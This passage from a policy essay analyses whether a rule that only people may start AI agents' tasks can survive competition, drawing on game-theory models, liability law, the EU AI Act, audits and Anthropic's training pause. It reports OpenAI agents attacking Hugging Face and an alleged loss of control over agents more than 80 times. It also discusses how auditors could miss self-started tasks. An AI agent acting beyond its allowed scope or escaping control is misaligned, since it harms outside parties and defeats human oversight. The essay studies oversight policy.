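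*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers are slower and pay extra, but only unsafe developers bear the risk. Agent failures so far have fallen between these two cases, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company and this caused trouble for OpenAI too.

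Whether competitors keep the rule depends heavily on who bears the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players whose fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, and they race however large the shared catastrophe is. In terms of the single round, a disaster that the competitor might cause anyway adds little to $c$, because a company can't avoid it by restraining itself.

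Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting firms watch and answer each other. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed share $v$ of their top speed. Once the leader's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its competitor's lowers them at rate $\beta$. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

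| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-v)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above $(1-v)\alpha$ | Pacing; a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its competitor never does |

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models for a fixed time before release. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, for the same reason that $k$ matters in the repeated game. For example, suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $v = 0.5$, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Raising that hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the longest delay at which pacing survives, from about 0.2 to 0.6 units of time.

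Their model is about the speed of development, not who starts tasks, but it suggests why a general ban on self-started work is hard to keep. Most of what the ban covers, such as invoice reminders, is in the low-hazard range where firms cannot sustain restraint. A ban on only the few tasks that could seriously damage the whole industry is much more likely to last.

Openness also seems to have opposite effects in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information adds danger because a team that learns of a close competitor can only respond by taking more risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees a competitor speed up can retaliate, and the threat of retaliation keeps both slow. An inspector who reports whether a company is keeping its promises, but not how advanced its AI is, might preserve that threat while avoiding most of the danger.

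### Whether demand makes self-starting agents inevitable

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are trying to make AI act more independently because users want it and investors are excited about it. It also argues that longer tasks require more initiative, so training a model to complete them will produce initiative whether or not the company wants it.

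The technical argument is strong for subtasks. An agent working alone for a week has to decide many things for itself, and OpenAI's agents showed how much an agent can decide on its own. The argument is weaker for starting new tasks, because even a model with plenty of initiative can run in a harness that operates only when a person starts it. The commercial argument is the more serious threat to the rule, since demand gives companies a reason to change the harness.

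In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Regulation, professional norms, organizational inertia and political resistance slow adoption. Two of them made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, a hospital or bank may keep human approval for years after the technology makes it unnecessary, because its procedures are slow to change.

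But inertia, unlike a rule, delays careful and careless uses alike, and it ends once an organization has adapted. Kapoor and colleagues themselves object to making it a goal to preserve the status quo. Organizations can also be least cautious where caution matters most. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is advancing faster than the ability to protect against the risks.

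An essay by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calls the large-scale deployment of AI agents "not inevitable, but a choice". But thousands of companies make that choice separately, each watching the others. Karpf (2026) makes the point more usefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that new technologies tend to go where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. If so, people who want the rule to last should spend less time persuading companies and more time changing $g$, $c$, $q$ and $p$.

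### Liability and the California lawsuit

Liability makes a company pay for harm it does to others, which moves that harm into $c$ or $p$. The first large test began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

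Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Taking away those profits would be a particularly direct remedy because it removes $g$ itself, but it would be difficult because someone would have to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from careless testing. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

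A win for California would make carelessness with agents more expensive, but it would not create a rule about who starts tasks. The outcome will probably depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and a company could meet or fail that standard whether or not its agents choose their own work.

The case also illustrates how weak detection can be. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company refused to give investigators detailed information about all of the incidents. No court has ruled on any of this. But if a company can take days to notice what its own agents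 are doing, its competitors will usually take longer to notice.

Heavier penalties may make breaches harder to detect, because they give companies a reason to keep fewer records and share less with investigators. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the breach itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability and add regulation to it. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. One reason, visible in the single round, is that no court can collect more than a company has, so the threat of liability is too small where the possible harm is largest.

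### Europe's oversight duty

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty of human control. Providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, recognize when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

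The duty requires that a competent person be able to follow what a high-risk agent is doing and step in. The agent could still choose its own tasks. Most office work is outside the high-risk categories, so the studio's invoice agent would be unaffected.

European companies also don't have to meet the duty yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards weren't ready and that the rules would burden European companies. Competitive pressure can therefore weaken a legal rule as well as a voluntary one, though legislatures take longer to give way than companies do.

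### Inspectors, insurers and customers

Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work within an AI company and have roughly the same access as its employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls them the key step in making slowdown promises verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. In the repeated game, embedded evaluators would shorten $k$. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

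Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. They could find out whether its research agents choose their own experiments, which no competitor could see from outside. But competitors will never learn of a breach unless the evaluators are free to publish it. This approach suits a handful of large developers, but nobody could put inspectors into every business that runs an agent.

Insurance could reach those smaller businesses. An insurer can charge more for agents that start their own work, which turns a rare, large loss into a yearly bill that managers notice. It can also refuse to pay if the business broke the policy's conditions. But a policy that covers agents' mistakes at a flat price weakens the incentive to keep the rule. If it pays three quarters of the losses in the single-round example, $c$ drops from 4 to 1 and the necessary chance of detection rises from 30% to 45%.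 Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business without cover bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to be careful if it knows about the exclusion.

Customers' trust could make restraint profitable. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices pressure others to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it describes a real mechanism that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out.

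Pressure from outsiders works best on practices they can see and care about. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study quickly lost trust in agents that overstepped, so customers may well punish a company whose assistant does the same. But they have little reason to object to an assistant that finds an unpaid invoice and asks whether to chase it.

### Anthropic's delay as a test of acting alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. No law required the delay, and it did not depend on competitors agreeing to it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than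 100 technical employees to safety projects and that current products were unaffected.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because other research continues during the pause, so a company might lose some sales to a competitor without slowing the field much.

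Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Lifland considers this the more useful step. His group's forecasting model predicts that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the model predicts would cause a delay of about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

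The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests that a company will accept less restraint alone than its chief executive thinks everyone should accept together, as a prisoner's dilemma predicts. Anthropic was also winning the race, as Karpf noted in September, and a leader can slow down for a few weeks without falling behind.

The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*. This is weak evidence against the idea that markets immediately force companies to abandon any restraint, since it covers only one morning's trading and the stock had just fallen below its offering price.

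Anthropic's delay will be harder to sustain if a competitor releases a much better model before training resumes. The delay is also weak evidence about whether companies will limit agents' initiative, because less than six weeks earlier Anthropic had introduced Duet, which let its current models start more tasks themselves.

### Checking who started a task

These pressures can work only if somebody can tell whether a company has broken the rule. That is nearly impossible from outside the company, because a payment reminder looks the same whether a person or an AI agent decided to send it.

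Inside the company, an auditor can ask which person started each task. But if the owner told an agent in January to "keep our cash flow healthy", the answer for every later reminder, discount and sales pitch is the owner. A manager could also schedule an agent to run every half hour and look for something worth doing, and every task that followed would have a human origin of a sort because a person created the schedule.

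Suppose that 2% of a company's agent tasks have no proper human origin. An auditor who checks 18 tasks at random has about a 30% chance of finding at least one, which would be enough in the single-round example. But if the company's instructions are broad enough to plausibly excuse nine in ten of those tasks, the auditor has to check about 179 to have the same chance of finding one that can't be excused. The auditor can make up for this by sampling more tasks, but more sampling won't settle a dispute in which the company insists that a task was within its instructions.

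A better audit would examine the instructions themselves. The auditor could show an outsider an instruction and 50 past situations, and ask in which ones the agent should have started work. The outsider should get almost all of them right for the Monday reminder about invoices more than 14 days late, but would do little better than guess for "keep our cash flow healthy". This would make the earlier test of a standing instruction measurable, although companies and auditors would still have to agree on a passing score.

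### Three versions of the rule

We can use the same inequality to compare a total ban on self-started tasks with narrower rules. An agent that may propose tasks keeps much of the available speed, so a company gains less by breaking a propose-only rule. A rule limited to serious actions restricts the agent even less. Much of the harm from those actions falls on outsiders, which lowers $c$, but courts and customers punish serious harm more heavily, which raises $p$. The figures below are again invented.

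| Rule | $g$ | $c$ | $p$ | Detection needed | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people may start tasks | 10 | 4 | 20 | 30% | An auditor with complete logs and narrow instructions |
| Agents may propose tasks, and people approve them | 6 | 4 | 20 | 10% | An auditor who compares approvals with actions |
| Only people may start or approve irreversible or high-stakes actions | 4 | 2 | 40 | 5% | The banks, cloud providers and others that carry out the action |

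A total ban on self-started tasks requires the most monitoring and is the hardest to check. It also gives companies the strongest reason to relabel what they are doing, because they lose the most by complying.

A propose-only rule leaves a clearer record, because each task should have an approval with a name and a time. But an agent could do almost the whole job and call it preparation, so the rule has to state what an agent may do before it asks. It might allow reading and drafting but not contacting anyone. The approvals may also mean little if customers approve nearly every request or turn the requests off, as Claude Code users do with requests to run a command.

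The narrowest rule is the easiest to enforce, but the words "irreversible" and "high-stakes" need definitions. A sent email can't be taken back, but most emails are harmless, and a deleted file may be easy to restore from a backup. A list of named actions would work better than a general principle. It should cover payments above a certain amount, deletion of the only copy of a record, access to outside systems and changes to the agent's own permissions. The list must also apply to subtasks, because a list that exempted them would have allowed the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would still need a daily cap on self-started tasks to limit small errors.

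Payments show that such a rule can survive competition. Since 2019, EU law has required banks to make customers confirm most electronic payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Banks may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, but only until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100 in total, so nobody can avoid it for long by splitting a large payment into small ones. Many shops would prefer a faster checkout, and a bank without the check might win customers, but the law applies to every bank. Banks can also enforce the rule without knowing whether a person or an agent first decided to buy something.
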